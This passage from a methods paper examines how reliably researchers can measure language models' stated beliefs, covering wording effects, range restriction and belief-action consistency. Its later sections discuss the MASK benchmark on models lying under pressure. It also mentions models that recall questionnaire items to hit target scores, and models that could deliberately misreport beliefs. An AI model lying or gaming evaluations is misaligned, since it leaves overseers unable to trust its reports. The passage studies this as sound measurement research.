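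Studies that measure agreement between labels show a similar benefit from using more wordings. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that asked a model to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts for 71 percent of the questions on average. When Liu took the majority label from each group of ten prompts, agreement between groups rose to 95 percent. If Liu drew the groups at random from the 20 prompts, two groups would share five prompts on average, which would account for some of the increase. Agreement percentages also can't replace variance components in the formula for G, because they don't measure how much the items differ.

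### Individual propositions and overall averages

The number of wordings needed also depends on whether the study will report a reading for each proposition or only an average over all of them. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, address the second case for accuracy on a benchmark. They run a reference model on the benchmark with 100 random variations of the prompt and treat the mean and variance of the 100 scores as the true values. They then look for the smallest number of prompts whose mean and variance fall within 0.01 of those values at least 90 percent of the time, though their rule uses the 95th percentile of the deviations and so is slightly stricter. This number varied by benchmark and model.

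If accuracy varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.02, keeping the mean within 0.01 of its true value in 95 percent of cases would take about (1.96 × 0.02/0.01)² ≈ 15 independent prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it would take about 138, but the procedure would return only about 60. It can never return more than 100, because the deviation shrinks to zero as the subset approaches the full set of 100 prompts. A researcher who gets a number as large as 60 should repeat the procedure with a bigger reference set.

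These numbers don't carry over to individual beliefs. In the invented study, the average log-odds over the 50 propositions varies between wordings with a variance of

Var(W) + Var(I)/50 + Var(S)/50 = 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.008 = 0.118,

if the researcher takes one sample per cell. Nearly all of this comes from the general effect of the wording, because the interactions mostly cancel out over 50 propositions. For the reading of a single proposition, the interaction is the largest source of error. An instrument with strong interactions but no general shifts would need very few wordings for a stable average and many for stable readings of each claim.

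Averages over many questionnaire items can also be stable enough to compare models even when many of the individual answers are not. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 47 questionnaires to 50 models at temperature 1, and some items occurred twice. For the three items repeated with identical prompts, the models gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. Each model's average over these items in one set of questionnaires correlated at 0.915 with its average in the other. But someone who wants to know whether a model believes one particular claim can't average over other claims, and has to ask about that claim more times.

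### How precise the estimates are

The 1,500 readings in the invented study are not 1,500 independent observations, since many of them share a proposition or a wording. Treating them as independent would give the overall average a standard error of √(2.00/1500) = 0.04. The correct figure is

√(1.00/50 + 0.10/6 + 0.50/300 + 0.40/1500) = 0.20,

about five times as large. Lin warns that ignoring such dependence exaggerates statistical significance, and recommends multilevel models or a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of related readings.

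To calculate intervals for the components and coefficients in a reliability study, the researcher should resample both propositions and wordings. Each round draws 50 propositions and 6 wordings at random with replacement, keeps all the samples for each chosen pair, and recalculates the estimates. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results for each estimate gives its interval. Resampling individual readings instead would treat the propositions and wordings as fixed, so the intervals would be too narrow for claims about new ones.

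This bootstrap tends to overestimate the single-reading coefficient when there are few wordings, because a wording drawn twice in a round supplies two identical sets of readings, which look like perfect agreement. In the invented study, the typical bootstrap estimate would be near 0.58, compared with 0.53 from the original data. The researcher can subtract the difference from the ends of the interval, or simulate new data sets from the estimated components, which avoids duplicates but requires assuming a shape for the distributions.

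Fifty propositions are enough to estimate G well for the average of the six wordings, with five samples of each. If all the effects follow normal distributions, the estimate of 0.91 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.87 to 0.94. The variance of the general effect of wording is much less certain because its estimate depends on only six averages. That estimate is 0.10, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.66. A researcher who needs absolute agreement should therefore put more wordings in the pilot, even if that means taking fewer samples.

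*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how imprecise a reliability estimate can be when few models are compared. It reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite safety score, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval from 0 to 0.879. The main study covered over 60,000 scored answers, but only six models and four benchmarks. A standard calculation for a simple table of that size with the same coefficient gives an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the small number of models and benchmarks is enough to explain the width. Collecting more answers from the same six models would hardly narrow the interval. The paper reasonably concludes that no one should base a decision to release a model on such a composite score, and adds that its results do not show that the true reliability is zero.

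### When averaging over wordings fails

The formula for G assumes that the interactions of different wordings are independent, so that they tend to cancel out. Wordings by one author may share habits that push the readings for the same propositions in the same direction. Suppose that of the interaction variance of 0.50, 0.30 comes from the author's style and 0.20 from the individual wording. If one author writes ten wordings and the researcher samples each twice, the author's part does not average out, and the correct coefficient is

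1.00 / (1.00 + 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.75.

But a researcher who used only that author's wordings would count the 0.30 as part of the true score and report 1.30/1.34 = 0.97. With two wordings from each of five authors, the author component falls to 0.30/5 = 0.06 and the coefficient rises to 0.91. Using several authors, whether people or models, also lets the researcher estimate the author component separately. Author effects are a realistic worry, since Botas and colleagues found that models' sycophancy scores depended on which model had written the requests.

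Averaging cannot remove a bias that affects every acceptable wording, such as higher stated probabilities for claims about familiar subjects, because the bias is part of the true score. If the bias accounts for 0.30 of the proposition variance of 1.00 and is uncorrelated with the credence, averaging over ten wordings with two samples each still gives a G of 0.93. But the average's correlation with a perfect measure of the credence is at most √(0.70/1.07) = 0.81, compared with √0.93 = 0.97 for the same G without the bias.

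Combining readings can make a measurement worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Combining the models' ratings, either by keeping only unanimous judgments or by giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, moved the ratings further from the estimates of learning.

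Hardy and Kim then split the squared difference between ratings and learning into components for the transcript, the aspect of teaching, the model and the prompt. The model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in this error. They attribute much of the rest to the models' similar training. Part of it may instead come from noise in the estimates of learning, because every rating of a lesson is compared with the same estimate, and any noise in it looks like an error that all the models share. But this noise would not explain why the models agreed with one another more than with the observers.

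Liu found consistent errors in a task closer to belief measurement, in which models graded the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale. Only about 30 percent of the grades were exactly right, and Liu points out that a majority vote can reinforce a mistake that most prompts share. Exact agreement between two prompts ranged from 46 to 71 percent, depending on the pair. Liu calls the answers stable because all pairs agreed about equally often, but pairs can do that without agreeing much. Because the prompts often disagreed, using more of them would average out some of the errors, but not those that every prompt produces.

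## Checking what a reliability coefficient describes

A researcher can calculate a reliability coefficient correctly and still misinterpret it. The coefficient is a ratio of variances, so it depends on the instrument, what the researcher compared, and what changed between readings. Even for the right comparison, a high coefficient can come from readings that would stay the same whatever the model learned.

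### Range restriction

Suppose an instrument's errors, in log-odds, have a variance of 0.25. If the true scores of a set of propositions have a variance of 1.00, reliability is 1.00/1.25 = 0.80. If the true scores have a variance of only 0.10, reliability is 0.10/0.35 = 0.29. The instrument is equally precise in both cases, but reliability is lower in the second because the true scores differ less, an effect called range restriction.

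Reliability rises when true scores vary more and the error variance stays the same. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* explains that a brain-imaging study can raise its intraclass correlation by recruiting people who differ more in age. A researcher measuring belief can raise reliability in the same way by mixing obvious truths with obvious falsehoods. Suppose half the claims are like "Paris is in France", with an average log-odds of 3 (a probability of 0.95), and half are like "Paris is in Peru", with an average of −3. Within each half, the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. With the same error variance of 0.25, reliability is 9.09/9.34 = 0.97 for the whole set but 0.09/0.34 = 0.26 for the truths alone. The 0.97 shows only that the instrument can separate obvious truths from obvious falsehoods.

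The reliability of 0.26 is also easy to misread. The instrument would almost never classify a typical obvious truth as false, because it would take an error of six standard deviations to bring the score below 0.50. But the low reliability matters to a researcher who wants to know which obvious truths the model is most confident in, because it limits any correlation within that set to √0.26 = 0.51.

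Psychologists face the same problem when they use well-established experiments to compare people. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of a word's ink more slowly when the word names a different colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that this effect appeared in every attempt of a large replication project. An effect that is about the same size in everyone replicates easily, but it is hard to use for ranking people. Experimenters and researchers who study individual differences therefore mean almost opposite things by a "reliable" task.

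Both meanings can matter in one belief study. Suppose a researcher adds a sentence of evidence to each of 50 propositions. The true shifts in log-odds average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the error in each measured shift has a standard deviation of 0.50. The average shift has a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.25)/√50 = 0.08, so the effect is clear and should replicate. But the reliability of the individual shifts is only 0.04/0.29 = 0.14, so the data can hardly show which propositions shifted most.

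To guard against misreadings of this kind, researchers should report the standard deviations of the errors and of the true scores beside the coefficient. If a paper gives only the reliability r and the standard deviation of the readings, a reader can work out both:

error SD = SD(X) × √(1 − r)

true-score SD = SD(X) × √r.

The error standard deviation also shows how much two readings must differ before error alone becomes an unlikely explanation. *What we talk about when we talk about reliability*, a comment on a medical imaging study, recommends this kind of figure because it is in the units of the measurement. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation is 0.50 in log-odds, two readings of an unchanged credence will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.50 = 1.39 in 95 percent of cases. A single reading that rises from a probability of 0.50 to 0.80 only just exceeds that limit.

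A reader can predict reliability on another set of propositions by dividing the error variance by the variance of the new readings and subtracting the result from 1. This assumes that the errors are equally large in both sets. Disputed claims may well have larger errors than obvious ones, because answer order mostly affects close choices. It is therefore safer to estimate the error on the kind of claim the study is about.

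### The wrong facet

Some coefficients measure agreement between the items of a test rather than between repeated measurements of one item. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, by Louis Yiven Zhu, shows how easily researchers could confuse the two. Zhu put together 210 short answers to 15 science questions, with a checklist of ten points for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points each answer contained. Having built the answers, Zhu knew the correct verdicts.

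For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Zhu calculated KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have got almost the same value, so the low coefficient doesn't show that this judge was poor. It was right on 95 percent of the verdicts, and its total scores correlated with the correct totals at 0.92.

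KR-20 treats the ten points as ten measurements of one quality. If an answer about refrigerators mentions the coolant loop but leaves out the compressor, the two verdicts differ, and KR-20 counts the difference as error even though both verdicts are right. The correct verdicts on different points had an average correlation of 0.098, and for ten such items the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98/1.88 = 0.52. The calculation never compares two scorings of the same point, so it can't isolate the judge's errors.

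In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the observed 4.72 percent and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of including a point and 0.68 when those chances varied widely. In another comparison, judges with error rates of 10 and 20 percent got nearly identical values (0.451 and 0.457, respectively) because the second judge scored a more varied set of answers.

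The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly luck. Randomly scattered judge errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.07. So judge errors can affect KR-20, but nobody could work out the error rate from its value.

Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels. If the two values are similar, the coefficient mostly describes the test set. Zhu also simulated a judge that always repeats its verdict under fixed instructions, giving it a test-retest reliability of 1. When the instructions varied, the coefficient averaged 0.865, but single studies with only three versions of the instructions typically gave values from 0.67 to 0.99.

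*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory (2026)* reports that McDonald's omega, another measure of internal consistency, was high for real judges in most settings, including several where changing the prompt made a large difference. The paper also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability depends on how much the scored samples differ in quality, so range restriction remains a problem even when the researcher varies the prompts.

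Researchers could make the KR-20 mistake with beliefs by combining readings of different claims. Suppose a researcher asks a model for its credence in ten claims about each of 60 historical figures, such as that the person wrote a book, held public office or had children. Cronbach's alpha over the ten claims would be low even if the instrument had no error, because many people who wrote books never held office. Alpha would be much higher with the same instrument if the claims were ones such as that the person was born before 1800, died before 1890 or never flew in an aeroplane. Neither value would measure how far a credence moves when the question is reworded.

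The comparison with judges is limited because credences have no answer key. A judge's decision about whether an answer contains a point can be checked against the answer, but the truth of a claim doesn't determine a model's credence in it, so a reading of 0.60 for a true claim may be exactly right. Alpha calculated on the truth values is the value for a model that is certain and correct about every claim. It is a useful warning about the choice of claims, but it isn't the value for an error-free instrument. Error rates against the truth would mix the instrument's errors with inaccuracy in the model's credences. Taking readings in varied wordings is a better check here because it doesn't need an answer key.

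### Models and propositions

High coefficients can also come from comparing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models rated 240 statements about their own behaviour, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each model rated every statement 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras used 100 of the statements to form five scales, including verbosity and deference. The scales' internal consistency ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15.

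In these calculations each model counts as one case, so the true-score variance is the variance between models. The coefficients show that the questionnaire can distinguish the 25 models by how they describe themselves. The coefficients also apply to heavily averaged scores. A deference score combines 390 answers, from 15 runs of 26 statements. If the runs are interchangeable, a correlation of 0.965 between averages of 15 runs implies a correlation of only about 0.65 between single runs, and even a single-run score is an average over 26 statements.

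A belief study could report such figures without reliably measuring any single credence. The table below gives invented values for three models' stated probabilities for three propositions. Each cell shows the probability under the first wording, then under the second.

| Model | The Danube flows through Belgrade | Bolivia has more inhabitants than Paraguay | Lake Baikal lies in Mongolia | Average |
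|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| B | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| C | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Each model's average is the same in both wordings, so the averages correlate at 1 across wordings. Cronbach's alpha, with models as cases and propositions as items, is also 1. Yet within every model the two wordings rank the propositions in opposite orders, a correlation of −1. Pooling all nine pairs of readings hides this reversal, because the differences between models outweigh those within them and the correlation is 0.95.

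The opposite can happen with well-known facts. If all the models have nearly the same credences, each one may rank the propositions very reliably while the coefficient for comparing models is close to zero.

Differences between models can even count as error. *Same Text, Different Numbers (2026)* had seven models score texts on 13 characteristics, such as sentiment and integrity, to compare the texts. The average of the seven models had a mean generalizability coefficient of 0.84. Absolute agreement also counts a model's tendency to score all texts higher than another model does as error. By that measure, the mean fell to 0.72, and the coefficient for integrity fell from 0.76 to 0.51. These figures are for the panel of seven, so they don't apply to any one model used alone.

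A reader can check what a published coefficient describes by looking at what the rows were in the table it came from. For a claim about one model's credences, the rows have to be propositions, and all the readings have to come from that model. A study of several models should report a coefficient for each, since an average could hide one model with very unstable readings. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual and tested the consistency of its questionnaire answers separately.

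Contreras's coefficients also don't measure the effects of wording or format. The study included no paraphrase test. When scenarios with four possible replies replaced the rating scale, the new ordering of the models was unrelated to the old one (average correlation −0.07). The models' self-descriptions also had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of how the models behaved. Noise in those ratings can't explain this, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

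### Stability without content

Some readings repeat well because they don't depend on the model's evidence. The simplest case is a model that outputs a probability of about 0.95 for almost every proposition. Other cases are harder to spot because the readings differ between propositions.

A model may have memorized the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs (2025)* tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, knew the scoring rules and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model may also have seen published sets of true and false statements, with their answers, in training. A researcher can test for this by changing a detail so that the correct answer reverses. If a model gives 0.95 to "The Danube flows through Belgrade" and still gives 0.95 after "Zagreb" replaces "Belgrade", the reading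 probably depends more on the familiar wording than on the claim.

A model can also copy its earlier answer when the researcher repeats a question in the same conversation. If it copies with probability q and otherwise gives an independent new reading, the correlation between the two readings is

q + (1 − q) × r,

where r is the correlation without copying. With r = 0.40 and q = 0.75, the apparent reliability is 0.85. Where a study can't use fresh conversations, the researcher can edit the transcript to change an earlier "0.80" to "0.30" and see whether the next reading follows.

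A more general check is to add evidence and see whether the reading changes. Matthew Dixon does this with simulated cases in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. Each case has three possible states and some evidence, and the rules of the simulation determine the correct probability of each state. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and one that Dixon calls GPT-4.0-mini (apparently GPT-4o mini), chose among three coded answers. Dixon recorded the probability that each model gave each code and used 240 cases to fit a conversion from these probabilities to the correct ones. He then changed the prompts of other cases.

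| Change to the prompt | Result | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Estimate stayed within the preset margin | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | Estimate stayed within the preset margin | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Average shift in the answer probabilities | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| One piece of evidence replaced by contrary evidence | Average shift in the answer probabilities | 0.174 | 0.258 |
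| One piece of evidence replaced by contrary evidence | Estimate moved in the correct direction | 95.8% | 100% |

Paraphrasing was mostly harmless, but moving the evidence pushed the estimate outside the margin in 29 percent of cases for one model and 19 percent for the other, even though the information was the same. Testing only paraphrases would have missed this. Contrary evidence shifted the answer probabilities more than three times as far as an irrelevant sentence did. Leaving evidence out also made the estimates clearly less accurate, so the estimates did depend on the evidence.

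The results are encouraging, but the test was small. The rewording figures come from 24 cases and the figures on contrary and irrelevant text from 12, with two runs of each. Dixon also chose the contrary evidence that changed the correct probabilities most, so the test doesn't show whether the readings would respond to weaker evidence. He doesn't claim to have found what the models believe. The conversion was fitted to the correct answers, so the accuracy of the estimates partly reflects the fitting.

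### How far a reading should move

A credence should move by the right amount as well as in the right direction. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should triple the claim's odds, which adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the log-odds. Coin tosses make the correct shift easy to calculate. *Same Answer, Different Future (2026)* shows a model a record of tosses, adds 8, 16 or 32 new ones, and repeats its question about the next outcome. It aims to separate what a model believes from how much evidence the belief rests on.

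Suppose one record of a coin has 6 heads in 8 tosses and another has 34 heads in 48. Someone who starts with no view about the coin's bias (a uniform prior) should give heads a probability of 0.70 after either record. If 16 new tosses then include only 4 heads, the probability should fall to 11/26 = 0.42 for the short record but only to 39/66 = 0.59 for the long one. An instrument that returned a steady 0.70 for both records, and then a steady 0.50 for both after the new tosses, would pass a test of whether the probability falls but would miss the difference in how much evidence the records contain.

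Most claims don't come with exact probabilities, but *Hearsay or Fact? (2026)* uses a design that works without them. A model states its probability for a hypothesis before and after reading one sentence. The sentences come in pairs, one that strengthens the hypothesis and one that weakens it. A model that raised its probability after any added sentence would look responsive to evidence if tested only on supporting sentences. Dixon adds an irrelevant sentence as a third condition, which shows how much the probability changes merely because there is more text.

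*Hearsay or Fact?* also describes earlier work on how well models update. One study concluded that models update too little, but its main results covered direction and squared error and didn't directly compare the size of the models' shifts with people's. Imran and colleagues (2025) measured how closely token probabilities follow Bayes' rule in models without instruction training. This coherence correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size, so results from small models may understate how well larger ones respond.

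The before and after readings should use the same wordings, because a wording that raises both readings equally has no effect on the difference. In the previous section's invented study, the interaction between proposition and wording had a variance of 0.50, and sampling noise had a variance of 0.40. If the researcher uses the same ten wordings both times, with one sample each time, and each wording affects both readings equally, the average shift for one proposition has a standard error of √(2 × 0.40/10) = 0.28. With ten new wordings for the second reading, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.90/10) = 0.42. A true shift of 1.10 is nearly four standard errors in the first design and about two and a half in the second.

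Claims the model rates near 0.50 make the best test cases. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false should lower a credence of 0.50 to 0.25, but a credence of 0.99 only to 0.97. A researcher who tests only near-certain claims therefore cannot tell whether a model that keeps answering "99" is ignoring the evidence or just rounding.

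## Judging a claim about a model's beliefs in the light of reliability

Researchers usually measure a model's beliefs to support another claim, such as that the model doesn't act on what it says, that its beliefs explain its decisions, or that it lied. Unreliable measurements affect these claims differently. They make the link between belief and behaviour look weaker than it is, but they can also make a model seem to withhold knowledge or contradict itself on purpose.

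### A weak link between stated belief and behaviour

Suppose a model's stated probabilities for 200 propositions correlate at 0.30 with the prices it pays for bets on them. A researcher might conclude that the model largely ignores what it says it believes. But suppose the stated probabilities are single readings from the instrument in the invented reliability study, with a reliability of 0.53 across wordings, and the prices have a reliability of 0.60. The correction for attenuation gives

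0.30 / √(0.53 × 0.60) = 0.53.

The link is therefore moderate, though still well short of perfect.

If both reliabilities have a standard error of 0.06, Moss's formula gives a 95 percent interval from 0.29 to 0.77. With only 50 propositions and standard errors of 0.10, the interval runs from 0.06 to 1, so the smaller study could not distinguish a model that acts almost independently of its stated beliefs from one that acts exactly in line with them.

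The correction is valid only if the reliabilities are estimated from similar propositions and the same number of wordings and samples, and if all variation irrelevant to the claim is counted as error. The instrument's test-retest reliability of 0.79 excludes variation between wordings, and using it would give a corrected value of only 0.44. The errors in the two measures must also be independent, and they often aren't when the measures share a prompt.

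Researchers can check a corrected correlation by improving the measurement. Averaging ten wordings with two samples each would raise the reliability of the stated probabilities from 0.53 to 0.93. If the true correlation is 0.53, the observed correlation should then rise from 0.30 to about 0.40. If it stays near 0.30 in a large sample, one of the assumptions behind the correction was wrong.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour. To account for noise, it considers only the variance that can be measured reliably and calculates the share that is specific to one model. That share was about 0.04 for capability, where models largely agree on which subjects are hard, and about 0.97 for evaluations of how agents behave.

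Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Noise could produce this gap if the 0.35 came from an average over several models. If the scores were correlations, and the predictions had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.45, correcting for noise would give 0.37 and 0.36. Another result is harder to explain by noise. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Both sides of that comparison use the same answers, so noise in them favours neither.

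### Testing whether a belief explains decisions

Yamin and colleagues test whether a stated probability contains everything the model knows about an outcome when it makes a decision. Suppose a model states 0.40 for every patient in a group, then diagnoses some of them as ill. If 60 percent of the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only 20 percent of the others, the model must have used information that the 0.40 left out. In general, if B is the model's belief, A its action and Y the outcome, the condition is

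Pr(A | B, Y) = Pr(A | B).

Once the model's belief is known, its action should give no further information about the outcome. This holds if the case affects the model's choice only through its belief. The researcher doesn't have to know the model's preferences, and the model doesn't have to choose the best action every time. A second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

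The heart cases came from hospital records, the diabetes cases from a US telephone survey, and the fever and infant colic cases from probability networks built by a paediatric expert. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and it gave its probability for the condition in a separate conversation. Yamin and colleagues used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict whether the patient had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error. The figure for Llama on diabetes is calculated from the averages they report.

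| Condition | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. Another test, which estimates the dependence between action and outcome directly, rejected the condition in all 16. That test may reject too easily, because it compares each reading with its nearest neighbours, which can include other repetitions for the same patient, and these always have the same outcome. Yamin and colleagues kept each patient's repetitions together to prevent this problem in the random forest, but they describe no such step for the direct test. Choices clearly shifted in the required direction in 9 combinations and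 clearly violated that requirement in only one, Llama on fever.

### How random error can violate the condition

A model can act exactly on its credence and still fail the test if its stated probabilities are noisy. Suppose it states 0.50 for every patient in a group, but its credence is 0.70 for half of them and 0.30 for the rest. It diagnoses the condition at 0.70 and rules it out at 0.30. If its credences are well calibrated, 70 percent of the patients it diagnoses are ill, compared with 30 percent of the others. The action therefore adds information to the stated probability, and using both to predict illness lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, or by 16 percent.

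Averaged over all patients, the effect is smaller, because the action reveals little about patients far from the decision threshold. Suppose calibrated credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model diagnoses the condition above 0.50, and the errors are normally distributed. With an error standard deviation of 0.10, about the size Yamin and colleagues found when they repeated a prompt, adding the action reduces squared error by about 1 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the reduction is about 6 percent. Doubling the error increases the reduction this much because more patients are then close enough to the threshold for the action to be informative, and the action resolves more uncertainty about each of them.

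Resampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the heart disease results. It also fits poorly with GPT-5's results under minimal reasoning, where repeated readings varied nearly twice as much for fever as for heart disease, but the action improved predictions only for heart disease. Error specific to one wording is harder to rule out, because Llama's largest violation was on diabetes, where its stated probabilities also differed most between two prompts.

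Yamin and colleagues don't correct the test for random error. To check whether poor calibration explains the violations, they adjust the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. The dependence remained, and its estimate rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. But calibration could hardly have removed the dependence, because relabelling every 0.80 as 0.70 doesn't change which patients share a reading, so it can't add missing information. The method they used can also merge different readings into one, which discards information and may explain some of the increases.

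Averaging the five stated probabilities for each patient would test for resampling noise using the existing data. In the example above, this would cut the part of the improvement due to resampling by about 90 percent. Averaging over new wordings would test for wording error in the same way.

Whatever the cause, a violation shows that a single stated probability doesn't capture all the information behind the decision. It doesn't show that the model holds a different, unreported belief. Passing the test is weak evidence too. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies the independence condition, and the test can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model.

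### Inferring the belief from many answers

Instead of treating one stated probability as the belief, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects with some noise. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease, the game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. If z is the hidden belief, a stated probability has an average of z, and the log-odds of taking an action are

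α + β × logit(z),

where β is positive, and each question has its own α and β. The model can thus have a bias towards one action in a particular prompt and still act on the same belief.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. In tasks like these, a single reading from a strong model may be adequate for ranking cases, but it was a much poorer summary for weaker models.

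They also repeated the independence test with the inferred belief, and found average violations below 5 percent for highly capable models. This figure is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the percentages in the table because it comes from a different statistic. They inferred each belief from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which can hide part of a violation. A cleaner test would leave that decision out when inferring the belief.

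### Bets that seem to contradict a belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. Their paper has been cited under two titles, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* and *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. Smolin and Wilder cite it for the view that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues object that it gives no formal account of when beliefs and actions should correspond.

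Testing whether a model's bets match its stated beliefs requires an estimate of how many contradictions noise alone would produce. Suppose a model accepts an even bet whenever its credence is above 0.50, and its credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If its stated probabilities have an error standard deviation of 0.10, about 8 percent of them will fall on the wrong side of 0.50. If its betting decisions have independent errors of the same size, about 11 percent of the bets will seem to contradict the stated belief. Only a higher rate is evidence of a real inconsistency.

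The size of each contradiction also matters. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking at any credence above 1/3. If a model states 0.40 and declines the bet, its stated credence is within one standard deviation of that threshold, so error could easily explain the contradiction. A stated credence of 0.60 would be nearly three standard deviations away. The error may also be larger for some propositions than for others. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that repeated judgments of the same event vary most in the middle of the scale, so using an average error would underestimate how many contradictions near 0.50 arise by chance.

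Some refusals depend on how a decision is presented. Smolin and Wilder asked models to make equivalent decisions framed as bets, probability thresholds and costs of mistakes. Weaker models often needed a higher inferred belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under another framing, while the strongest models showed little difference. Declining a bet might therefore reflect reluctance to gamble rather than a low credence.

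### A claim that a model lied

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is intended to be accepted as true. Each of their 1,500 examples contains a prompt that pressures the model to assert something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. For most types of example, they also ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral setting, and add two indirect questions when the proposition is simply true or false. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer.

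If the neutral answers disagree or show no knowledge of the fact, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief. This is sensible, since a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. But the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies among all cases, and these cases are counted as cases without a lie, so a model with unstable answers can look honest. The table shows some of their results, with the last column calculated from them.

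| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Lied at least once in ten runs | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 35.8% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 42.1% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 63.0% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 71.2% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score in the full results, yet it was explicitly honest in only 13.9 percent of cases. In nearly three quarters of cases, it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. When it committed to an answer, it lied about half the time, a higher rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

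In Ren and colleagues' main analysis, models trained with more computation were less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60 across 27 models. The correlation weakened when they excluded cases in which a model had no belief, and with the ten-run score it disappeared. So part of the apparent decline in honesty arises because larger models hold more consistent beliefs and have more opportunities to lie.

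Leaving out these cases creates a different problem, because each model is then scored on different propositions. A small model might be scored only on the best-known facts, and a large one on obscure facts as well. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) have a similar problem in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, where they test whether models believe what follows from their other beliefs. They count only the cases where a model accepts both premises, so models with different beliefs are scored on different cases. Researchers can address this by also comparing models on the propositions about which all of them have consistent beliefs.

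Three matching answers don't prove that a belief is stable, either. Suppose a model says "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent of the time, whether or not anyone puts pressure on it. Its three neutral answers will agree in

0.70³ + 0.30³ = 37 percent

of cases. In about a third of those, the answer under pressure will differ from the three neutral answers, and the benchmark will record a lie. Requiring five matching answers lowers the share of cases that pass to 17 percent, but the answer under pressure still differs in about 31 percent of them.

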